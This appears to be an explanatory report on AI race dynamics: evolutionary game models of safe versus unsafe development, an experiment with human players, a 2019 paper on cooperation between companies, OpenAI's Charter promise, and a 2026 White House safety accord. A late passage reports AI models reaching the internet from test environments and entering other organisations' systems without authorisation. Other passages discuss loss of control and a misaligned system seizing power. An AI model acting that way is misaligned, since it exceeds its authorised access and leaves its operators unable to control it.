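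### Why returning the favour fails

In many repeated games, a player who cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move does very well, because they lose a little to a cheat in the first round but gain much more by cooperating with similar players. One might expect conditionally safe teams to preserve safety in the same way.

In a short AI race, a conditionally safe team falls half a step behind an unsafe one in the first round. It then moves at the same speed as its opponent, so it never catches up and loses the whole prize. Conditional safety therefore needs the same 78 percent risk to spread as unconditional safety does.

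Han, Pereira and Lenaerts had already noticed this in an earlier version of the model, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, where they wrote that such strategies lose "because of being nice initially". They proposed first building basic models of the AI race, which they called a "bidding war", then studying how teams could reward or punish one another, and finally studying what institutions could do. They argued that any remedy would have to act on the speed of development, because reciprocity might not be enough.

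### Where regulation helps

The two thresholds divide races into three zones.

| Zone | Risk when s = 1.5 | Best for the teams | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Dilemma | 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Compliance | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Regulation that enforces safety helps only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone, teams are already careful because carelessness ruins them. In the innovation zone, enforcing safety reduces their earnings. When p is 10 percent, for example, two unsafe teams expect to earn 69 each per round, while two safe teams earn 51 each.

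More competitors make the dilemma zone larger. The lower threshold stays at 33 percent, but the upper one rises to 88 percent with three teams and 94 percent with five. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and that team takes the prize.

A regulator would need to know which zone each race was in. According to The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, research centres are running hundreds of "AI races" towards different objectives, including digital marketing and military hardware. The risk in each is hard to estimate until people have used the technology widely, and by then it may be too late to change course.

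The innovation zone also depends on Han and colleagues' choice to count earnings per round, which makes finishing sooner a benefit in itself. If they had counted total earnings, two unsafe teams would have shared the same 10,000 as two safe ones while also taking a risk. Safety would then have been better for the group at almost any level of risk, and the innovation zone would have almost disappeared. Counting per round makes sense for a medicine that saves lives every month it is available, but less sense for a product that nobody urgently needs.

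The other choice is whose welfare to count. Han and colleagues calculate "social welfare" as the average earnings of the teams. Counting externalities as well would shrink the zone in which society does best without precautions.

### When the prize is far away

The results change when the race is so long that the prize hardly matters. If W is a million, a prize of 10,000 adds only 0.01 per round, so teams care mainly about the market. Two safe teams earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe teams earn 2 each if they avoid disaster. Safety is therefore better for the group only when the risk of disaster exceeds 50 percent.

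Conditionally safe teams do much better here, because losing the first round reduces their earnings by almost nothing. If nobody exposes unsafe teams, conditionally safe teams tend to displace them once the risk passes 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, the dilemma is reversed, and teams are more careful than is good for their earnings. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

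This advice depends on how the formulas treat a conditionally safe team that meets an unsafe one. The team skips precautions from the second round on, yet the formulas assign it no risk of a setback. If it ran the same risk as its opponent, conditional safety would spread only when that risk was above 50 percent, and the reverse dilemma would disappear. Han and colleagues get the same result when they assume that a disaster wipes out both teams' earnings.

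Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts leave open which kind of race AI developers are in. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this field, criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social setting. The 2019 model also gives teams no way to share safety benchmarks or test one another's systems, as laboratories can.

### Sanctions and rewards

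Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, gave the teams ways to influence each other in a short race. A punishing team always plays SAFE and slows down an opponent that has played UNSAFE, but also slows itself down. It might punish the opponent by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarding team also plays SAFE, and speeds up safe opponents by sharing knowledge or staff.

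Harsh punishment can work even when it stops the punishing team as well as its opponent. Neither team then wins the prize, but punishing teams still do well against one another. They can then spread whenever the risk is above 33 percent, which eliminates the dilemma zone.

When punishment sets the punisher back only a little and the punished team a lot, safe teams can beat unsafe ones even in the innovation zone, where teams earn more without precautions. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. In the example above, with a 10 percent risk, each team would earn 18 less per round under a sanction that made everyone safe. A blanket penalty for unsafe development has this effect because it applies at every level of risk.

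Rewards avoid the problem. Suppose a rewarding team gives up 1.5 steps of speed to add 3 steps to a safe opponent's speed. Two such teams each advance 2.5 steps per round, and rewarding teams can compete with unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 44 percent instead of 78 percent. But ordinary safe teams accept the help without returning it, so they soon displace the teams that provide it. In the innovation zone, unsafe teams then displace the ordinary safe teams, and innovation continues. In the dilemma zone, punishment usually suppresses unsafe play at least as well as rewards do, except when rewards are both large and very efficient.

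Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. In his 2022 overview, Han describes another option, in which teams may promise to be safe and face sanctions only if they break the promise. In the model, this greatly reduces unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone without over-regulating the innovation zone.

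The case against blanket sanctions depends on the case for an innovation zone. A regulator might reasonably allow a risky product that mainly endangers its maker, but if the product endangers the public, a rule that looks like over-regulation when only developers' payoffs are counted may be justified.

### Populations with a few dominant players

Any team in the 2019 model can meet any other. Real companies compete with only some firms, and a few have far more connections than the rest. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the teams on different networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* to see whether these differences matter.

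When every team had the same number of neighbours, as on a chessboard grid, the results barely changed. When a few teams had many connections and most had few, unsafe play became much rarer in both short and long races, and the dilemma shrank. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could concentrate on a small number of influential developers and let their example spread. That depends on smaller developers copying the larger ones' safety practices, as the model assumes they do.

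### What the disaster leaves out

In the one-shot model of 2013, a disaster is equally bad for every team. In the 2019 model, it ruins only the team that took the risk, so a careful team is safe from disaster and can lose only by coming second. This makes the dilemma zone more striking, since teams race to the bottom there even though each bears all the harm from its own disasters.

But it also means that the model describes fairly small accidents. A system that escaped human direction would ruin the competitors as well as its developer. Han and colleagues did test a version in which a disaster also takes some or all of the safe opponent's earnings, and the thresholds for a short race stayed the same. This is because a safe team racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, and in the example a disaster could take only another 0.6 per round from it. Losing the race is almost as bad as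 losing everything, as it is for a team with an enmity of 1 in the 2013 model.

The thresholds would make little sense if the disaster were human extinction, because the calculations don't include the people who would die. With s at 1.5, a risk of up to 33 percent would be acceptable in order to finish in two thirds of the time. With s at 3, the acceptable risk would rise to 67 percent. A company may choose to accept such odds when it is gambling only its own earnings.

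Gradual loss of control is outside this model for the same reason as in the 2013 one: complete safety removes all the danger.

The researchers had mixed views of the danger. In the bidding-war agenda, Han and colleagues wrote that the first AGI would probably be extremely powerful and might not be friendly to humans unless its makers developed and controlled it properly. They also worried that a race might lead people to reject AI altogether. In the 2019 paper, they said that popular images of AGI create "unrealistic expectations and unnecessary fears". By 2020 they were comparing the race to drug development and the search for a Covid-19 vaccine, and they described the risk as falling more on individual developers or users than on everyone. The journal version of the 2019 paper, *To Regulate or Not*, replaced "the race for AI supremacy" in its title with "an Idealised AI Race". Loss of control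 was part of the reason for starting the work, but the model describes developers who ruin themselves.

### An experiment with people

The model assumes that teams imitate success, which researchers can test. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play the race for money. They paired the participants and told them to imagine running competing companies. A safe choice moved a company one step and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company that had gone furthest won a prize worth £2.

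Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Both players could see each other's choices, earnings, progress and risk throughout.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Participants in both groups chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not usefully predict how they raced.

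The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted. Unsafe play was more common in this group, at 64 percent. But the researchers recruited the groups at different times, and the groups differed in other ways. For example, 69 percent of the people in the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference in unsafe play was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

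These figures are far from what evolutionary theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han updated the 2019 model by adding a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play the same game, reports the updated model's predictions at its main setting.

| Maximum risk | Predicted unsafe play | Observed unsafe play |
|---|---|---|
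| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han could bring the model closer to the data by assuming that people imitate success only weakly and often switch strategies at random. That is a considerable concession, because imitation of success drives the model.

The design may explain why a maximum risk of 90 percent did not deter people. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win. That round carries a risk of 10 percent, one ninth of the maximum, and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to 99 units, where the prize is 100. Participants could therefore gain by being slightly unsafe, however high the maximum was.

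### What people reacted to

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that unsafe choices tended to follow earlier unsafe choices. In one analysis, the odds of a participant choosing the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. People whose first choice was unsafe were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

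The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The estimates also suggest that, after choosing unsafe themselves, players were more likely to do so again if they were ahead.

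Even the reaction to opponents is uncertain. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the estimated effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found these patterns by exploring the data and that the patterns do not establish cause and effect. A new experiment could test them, perhaps by having some participants play against a computer programmed to switch to unsafe play at a chosen moment.

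### From a laboratory game to a company

Companies seldom publish their safety decisions in detail, and nobody can rerun a real race with different incentives. In a laboratory game, researchers can set the incentives and record every choice. The results can show that a general assumption about people is wrong, such as the assumption that they will be more careful whenever carelessness has worse consequences for them. They can also suggest what to look for in companies, such as whether one developer shortening its testing leads others to do the same.

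This experiment cannot show that competition makes people less safe, because it had no comparison group who developed the technology alone. The participants also risked only a few pounds over about 20 minutes, and their setbacks harmed nobody else. A company might be more cautious than an individual because its directors can overrule one another, its engineers can resign, and its reputation outlasts any one product. Investors who want quick returns might have the opposite effect.

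The wording of a game can also affect how it is played. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same race. Qwen never chose the unsafe option when the instructions described a technology race, but it did so up to about a third of the time when they described a different scenario with the same payoffs. People may be similarly sensitive to wording, and the 2026 instructions asked them to compete for "technological supremacy".

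Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that more transparency and monitoring could reduce the pressure to match a competitor's unsafe choices. But their participants already had complete information about each other and still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. They couldn't make binding agreements or punish someone who broke one, so when they saw an opponent cut corners, they could do little except cut corners too.

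## The 2019 OpenAI paper on cooperation between companies

Real companies have more options than the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment because they can publish their plans, share research and ask governments for rules. In July 2019 Askell and colleagues asked which of these might prevent a race to the bottom. They argued that AI companies have weaker reasons than most companies to make safe products, and that competition weakens them further. But a company's choice also depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and companies can change those expectations. The paper contains one small table of payoffs and no new data, and they call it the beginning of a research programme.

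### What counts as responsible development

Askell and colleagues write about "responsible development" rather than the single quantity called safety in the race models. A company meets this standard if most people would tolerate the risk of harm from its system, given how severe the harm could be, and would accept the evidence behind the risk estimate. A company that released a harmless system without checking it would therefore not meet the standard.

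The standard covers safety, security and social impact. Safety means the system works as intended, and security means attackers cannot subvert or misuse it. Work on social impact involves looking for wider damage, such as unemployment, military conflict or threats to political institutions, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risks.

Responsible development can have drawbacks for a company besides the time it takes. A speed limit makes a self-driving car safer but less useful. A company that declines to build a facial recognition system because it would threaten civil liberties gives up the revenue.

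### Why the usual incentives may be weak for AI

In most industries, companies have reasons to be careful because customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues doubt that any of these pressures works well for AI.

Customers need to know which products are dangerous, but they cannot judge the safety of a complex AI system by looking at it, any more than passengers can judge aviation software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if the first failure may be catastrophic. The developer may not know whether its system is safe either, because even specialists struggle to explain a neural network's decisions. An overconfident company will then spend too little on safety without meaning any harm.

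The victims may also not be the customers. Biased software that rates defendants before trial harms the accused, not its buyers. Courts can correct this only when they can identify a culprit who can pay. Many companies might contribute to a decline in trust in online information, for example, so it would be hard to hold any one of them liable. In a very large disaster, a company worth $1 billion might cause $50 billion of damage, but it can lose only $1 billion, so it has little financial reason to care about the rest.

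Regulators had few AI-specific rules in 2019, and writing good ones requires a detailed understanding of the technology. Companies can also move to another country, so governments might compete by offering lenient rules, as New Jersey did. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, describes a hypothetical company that sells software for drones. The software's failure rate satisfies the regulator, but the company designed the feature that explains the software's decisions to reassure people, and its explanations are misleading. The regulator lacks the expertise to notice. Competitors do the same, and nobody finds out until there is a catastrophe.

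All three incentives would be even weaker if AI progress came in a sudden leap, because a company whose system was years ahead of the others could undermine its competitors or seize resources before customers or courts had time to respond. Askell and colleagues treat such a leap as a hypothesis and conclude that, if it happened, checks before release would do more good than penalties afterwards.

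Competition further weakens the incentive to invest in safety. A company that was certain to be first would invest as much in safety as customers, courts and regulators made worthwhile. With a rival close behind, it may earn more by spending that money on speed. Companies could keep cutting safety spending until winning was barely worth anything. A company might even release a system it considered worse than no system at all, if it thought its rival's would be worse still.

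In this reasoning, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, but they use the assumption to study a bad case, since most other motives, such as wanting to avoid hurting people, favour caution. They also warn that treating companies as purely selfish can help make them selfish.

### Why drug companies do not race to the bottom

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, so one might expect them to skimp on safety in the same way. In a talk at Harvard in April 2019, Askell raised the general question of why such corner-cutting is not more common in other private markets, according to the Berkman Klein Center's announcement, *Having our cake and eating it too* (2019).

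According to the paper, established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. Government regulation, self-regulation, lawsuits and customers together raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. Drug companies still race, but they have less to gain from skimping on safety. Alder and Birch would also have less to gain if a court made them pay for part of the damage they cause.

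Askell and colleagues call this the most plausible explanation but do not test it. They acknowledge that a big technical lead may not be the best goal in a technology race, or that some unidentified factor may discourage skimping on safety. Either might also protect AI. Nanotechnology in food offers some support for their explanation, since researchers there have also worried that the desire to develop quickly conflicts with managing risk. If new industries have this problem and old ones mostly do not, the reason may be the rules and lawsuits that accumulate over time.

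The paper mainly recommends what companies can do themselves, so it matters which of the four mechanisms has the most effect. Its two main examples of self-regulation are the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. American nuclear companies created the institute after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and it inspects plants and shares the results within the industry. Observers generally rate the institute as more successful than Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor the institute's work and impose meaningful sanctions.

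### A race with no finish line

The argument requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but not a final prize like the one in the 2013 model. Askell and colleagues think companies may instead be in a perpetual race, each trying to stay ahead of the others year after year. The pressure to skimp on safety remains as long as several companies are competing and none has an entrenched lead. Research on perpetual races suggests that they tend to end in monopoly, and a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

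A perpetual race also makes cooperation easier, because a company that cheats will meet the same rivals again. Suppose that Alder and Birch repeat their contest with each new product, and that each will keep testing only while the other does. A company that cuts testing gains 10 million dollars once. In every later contest, both companies cut testing and each earns 30 million instead of 60 million. If each contest has more than a one in four chance of leading to another, a company that cheats can expect to lose more than it gains.

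Retaliation is much less useful in a race that one victory could settle. In the evolutionary model of Han and colleagues, teams that copied their opponents did badly in a short race for a large prize and well in a very long one. Askell and colleagues note that extremely rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played only once. Rapid progress would therefore remove the threat of retaliation, and customers and courts would be unable to keep up.

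### The five factors

Askell and colleagues return to the two-company table, with letters for payoffs, to find out what makes cooperation more likely. A company cooperates by keeping up its investment in responsible development and defects by letting that investment fall. In both cases, it competes on everything else. The letters below are Alder's payoffs.

| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
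| **Alder cooperates** | a | b |
| **Alder defects** | c | d |

Let p be the probability, in Alder's opinion, that Birch will cooperate. Alder should cooperate if:

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Five changes make this more likely. The examples come from OpenAI's post.

| Factor | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Higher p | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | Higher a | Risk specialists from different companies meet to exchange methods |
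| Low exposure | Higher b | Electronics makers need lead-free solder to sell in the EU, so those that comply lose little if another refuses |
| Low advantage | Lower c | A USB connector that departs from the standard does not fit most devices |
| Shared downside | Lower d | The Three Mile Island accident hurt the whole nuclear industry, which then paid for inspections |

A footnote in the paper swaps b and c, but its table and main text use them as they appear here.

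Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 4 to Alder, unreciprocated cooperation 0, exploiting a cooperative rival 3, and mutual defection 2. If p is the probability that its rival cooperates, cooperating is worth 4p and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Alder should cooperate if p is above two thirds. If both companies come to see a careless race as more damaging, and mutual defection falls to 1, defecting is worth only 2p + 1 and the threshold drops to one half. The threshold also drops to one half if the value of mutual cooperation rises to 5, that of unreciprocated cooperation rises to 1, or that of exploiting a cooperative rival falls to 2.

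Trust matters here because Alder gets 4 from cooperating with a careful rival and only 3 from exploiting it. In the original game, Alder and Birch each preferred to exploit a careful rival, so in a single contest neither would test even if it trusted the other completely. Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem broadly enough to include both games, but in the original game trust can help only after somebody changes the payoffs or makes the contest repeat.

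Comments by the heads of two AI companies give some evidence of which game they think they are playing. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Taken at face value, their answers mean that both men prefer mutual restraint to winning a reckless race but lack confidence in the others, though executives risk little by supporting a pause that nobody expects to happen.

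Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If a new law makes cheating less profitable for Alder, Birch has more reason to trust Alder, and Alder can then expect more cooperation from Birch. A loss of trust can spread in the same way. To keep one mistake or misunderstanding from ending cooperation, Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness.

They also list what the table leaves out. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, they can defect without realising it, and it may be unclear whether a company has kept an agreement. Rendall and colleagues make the related point that developers who are all trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. If ten developers each make an honest judgement, the most optimistic may release a system that the other nine consider too dangerous. That developer would not think of itself as defecting, and the others could trust its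 good intentions completely without being any safer.

### The four strategies

Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies, which they expect to help with at least one of the factors without doing much harm to the rest.

Companies and researchers can promote accurate beliefs about cooperation. Some people think that developers can safely ignore the risks, or that rivals' interests are more opposed than they are. Public statements can correct these beliefs and show each company that the others share its concerns. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, for example, commit their signatories to avoiding an arms race. Hostile talk about rivals can have the opposite effect and become self-fulfilling. But this strategy works only where pessimism about cooperation is mistaken, because accurate information will not persuade a company to cooperate if it correctly believes that its rival will cut corners.

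Companies can also work together on research they all need, such as mathematical methods for verifying what a system will do, common benchmarks, datasets for safety research, and defences against fake audio and video. Shared solutions make precautions cheaper, so a company loses less by being careful alone and gains less by being careless. Joint work also shows each company what the others are doing. But it must comply with competition law, and results can be hard to separate from a company's product plans. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate? (2025)* describes further risks when the partners are rival states: safety research can make systems more capable as well as safer, a rival may benefit more from the results, and the work can expose sensitive technology.

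A third possibility is to open AI development to outside scrutiny. A company can publish the principles behind its decisions, explain why it released or withheld a system, admit visitors to its laboratory, or pay outsiders to find flaws. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because of safety and security concerns, and shared it early with a few research partners. Askell and colleagues favour gradual openness, in which each side discloses a little and waits for the other to respond before it risks more. They think private data and systems that are easy to misuse should stay closed.

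Finally, governments, customers, donors and the companies themselves can encourage high standards by praising careful developers and criticising careless ones, directing money towards responsible products, or supporting legal penalties. One AI-specific suggestion is to give cooperative companies early access to the newest computing hardware. This would suit the purpose because faster hardware could help a company make up some of the time it spent on precautions. Askell and colleagues think that good incentives would improve all five factors, but they leave open who should design the incentives and how.

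### Whether openness makes a race safer

The recommendation to be more open is in tension with Armstrong and colleagues' warning in the 2013 report about a "curse of too much information". Askell and colleagues cite that report on the danger of close competitors but do not discuss this warning when they recommend openness.

The 2013 warning is about information on a company's *capability* (how good its technology is), whereas openness builds trust mainly by revealing its *conduct* (what precautions it takes). This distinction removes much of the conflict between the two ideas.

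The two kinds of information affect different parts of the payoff table. If Alder learns that Birch tests its systems thoroughly, p goes up, but if it learns that Birch's technology is almost level with Alder's, c goes up because a small gain in speed might decide the race. In the example with a threshold of two thirds, raising c from 3 to 3.5 means Alder needs to be 80 percent sure of Birch before it cooperates. If c reached 4, no realistic amount of trust would be enough. News that Birch was far behind could lower c and make cooperation easier. This fits the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that public knowledge of capabilities can make a race more or less dangerous.

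Most of the disclosures that Askell and colleagues recommend concern a company's conduct, but some also reveal its capabilities. A company that publishes a model's code for others to examine also shows rivals what the model can do. To avoid this in an agreement about testing, an outside inspector could confirm that a company had run the tests but keep the scores private.

When companies agree to limit their speed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, information about a firm's conduct can't be separated from information about its capability. The evidence that a firm is keeping to the agreed pace is the capability of its unreleased models, so a firm that hides its capability also hides whether it is keeping to the agreement.

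Openness about conduct increases trust if it shows that a rival is careful, but it may instead show that the rival is careless and encourage others to be careless too, as the pattern of play in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment suggests.

AI companies have also become less open since the paper appeared. In 2019 Askell and colleagues could still describe AI research as highly open. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics (2024)* describes a shift to much greater secrecy over the following years and argues that regulators could require disclosure, even if only to government officials. Rendall and colleagues expect racing itself to encourage secrecy. If they are right, companies will find it hardest to build trust during a race, when they most need it. Companies also object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)*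 acknowledges this but concludes that carefully chosen disclosures need not be very burdensome, partly because companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

### Where loss of control fits

In this paper, a race that goes badly produces systems that are riskier than either society or the companies would like. The resulting harm ranges from biased lending decisions to irreversible catastrophe. Askell and colleagues describe the catastrophes only briefly, mentioning AI systems that control power grids or nuclear weapons, and a system with a faulty objective that becomes part of critical infrastructure. In these cases people would lose control of a particular system, perhaps with terrible consequences, but the system would not be trying to take power.

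The paper comes closest to discussing an AI takeover in a footnote on Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough for world domination. The footnote concerns a company that gains this advantage through its AI, after which competitors and courts could no longer restrain the company. A misaligned system that seized power would violate the paper's standard that the risk of irreversible catastrophe must be very low. This would be an extreme safety failure, but the paper's argument does not depend on it.

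The paper's account of responsible development can cover gradual loss of control more easily than the race models can. It includes social impact, so a system that works perfectly can still fall short of it. Threats to political and social institutions might include a slow transfer of decisions from people to machines, although Askell and colleagues do not mention such a transfer.

Their standard is poorly suited to detecting this loss of human influence, however, because it is applied to one system at a time. A program that handles one company's purchasing reduces human influence only slightly, and most people would tolerate the risk, but the loss comes from thousands of companies using such programs. Cooperation between AI developers would not necessarily prevent it either, because customers could keep handing over decisions even if every developer tested its systems thoroughly and kept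 every promise to its rivals.

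## OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing, and later pledges

A company that wants its rivals' trust can publicly promise how it will behave in a race. AI developers have made several such promises since 2017. The most unusual is in OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, in which the company promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI and to help it instead. Later promises mostly concern testing and oversight, and do not limit how fast companies can race.

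### Race avoidance before the Charter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. The signatories agreed, under the heading "race avoidance", that teams developing AI should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. The one-sentence principle does not specify the standards, what cooperation would involve, or who would check compliance.

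GoodAI, a research company in Prague, planned to open a public competition for practical proposals in January 2018. Its organisers, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, hoped to prevent developers from neglecting safety or breaking agreements in order to finish sooner, and to prevent a select few from keeping the benefits of the technology for themselves. Entrants could submit essays, solutions or ways of analysing the problem, and the judges would favour ideas that most improved humanity's chances of a good future.

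Rosa and colleagues wrote that people were a greater risk than AI at the time, and that alarm in the media could lead to excessive regulation. They assumed that developers in 2017 were competing over narrow systems, and that a winner-takes-all race for general AI might begin in perhaps 15 years. Since competition can be useful, they preferred to talk of managing the race rather than "avoidance". One idea from their preparatory workshop in Tokyo was that coming second needs to be acceptable.

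### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's Charter shows how a company might accept second place. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It said it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve this. In the 2013 model, a company that really held this view would have an enmity close to zero towards a careful rival.

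OpenAI feared that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A developer that skips a precaution early in a race may be able to go back to it, but near the end, a rival might overtake the developer during the months it needs for testing.

OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

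OpenAI's promise to stop competing appears in the Charter under the heading of long-term safety, next to a commitment to do the research that would make AGI safe. A separate passage covers people who use AGI to harm humanity or concentrate power, so the promise mainly concerns systems that go wrong. OpenAI did not describe the disaster that might follow if developers rushed to finish AGI, or mention the extreme case, which would be a misaligned system seizing power.

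### When the promise would matter

The 2013 model gives an idea of how much such a promise could reduce risk. If three teams know one another's capabilities, with enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the risk of disaster is 53 percent. If the second-place team withdraws, the risk falls to 19 percent, because the leader only has to stay ahead of the third-place team. If the third-place team withdraws instead, the risk stays at 53 percent, because the leader was cutting safety to stay ahead of the second-place team. The promise therefore reduces risk most when the closest challenger makes it, but that company also has the most to give up by keeping it.

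OpenAI's conditions narrow the promise further. The company would judge whether a rival had the right values, took safety seriously and was near success. The rival also had to get close to AGI "before we do", so OpenAI would have no duty to act while it believed it was level or ahead. In the 2013 model with public information, a race is most dangerous when it is nearly level.

The promise also excludes careless rivals. This is defensible, since helping a reckless project would make matters worse. But two companies that each thought the other reckless could both adopt OpenAI's wording and still race each other.

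In the Charter, OpenAI also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It therefore planned to compete for the lead until its promise to stop competing took effect.

### What became of the promise

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) describes the commitment in softer terms, as a clause about assisting other organisations to advance safety instead of racing with them in the late stage of AGI development. The company presented it alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, meant to reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit. According to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit business.

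In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no mention in them of stepping aside for another project, and concluded that the company would no longer do so. The principles do describe OpenAI working with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". In a policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named the new principles as its guide to building AI. But the Charter, including the promise, was still on the company's website that month, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds.

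OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic and its other rivals. This does not prove that it broke its promise, since it may never have believed that the conditions were met. The wording is loose enough that an outsider would struggle to prove a breach.

### The White House Accord of 2026

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to call for the industry to slow down. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that Amodei had urged this in an essay, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly supported. OpenAI also revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Amodei asked the US government to mediate between the companies or at least enable them to cooperate.

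The agreement that followed did not slow anyone down. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the accord is not limited to systems far more capable than humans.

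*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the four layers of control set out in the two-page text. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and make sure its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls independently. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company acts on the findings.

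The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They wrote that they were "committed to doing this", and that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the signatories announced no means of enforcement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

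The clause on hacking responds to recent events. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. In these cases operators temporarily lost control of a particular system. Better monitoring of alignment might also help prevent a sudden loss of control.

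The accord reflects a different view of competition from the Charter. In its 2018 promise, OpenAI assumed that racing and safety could conflict so badly that one side ought to stop. Duball reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If Huang was right, there could be no race to the bottom. Amodei, by contrast, spoke of the need to win the race "and win safely".

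### A race in 18 months or 69

The economist Li Gan applied a mathematical model to the accord in November 2026. In the model, three companies pass through a *takeoff period*, which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent and lets the companies choose how much to use for capability research.

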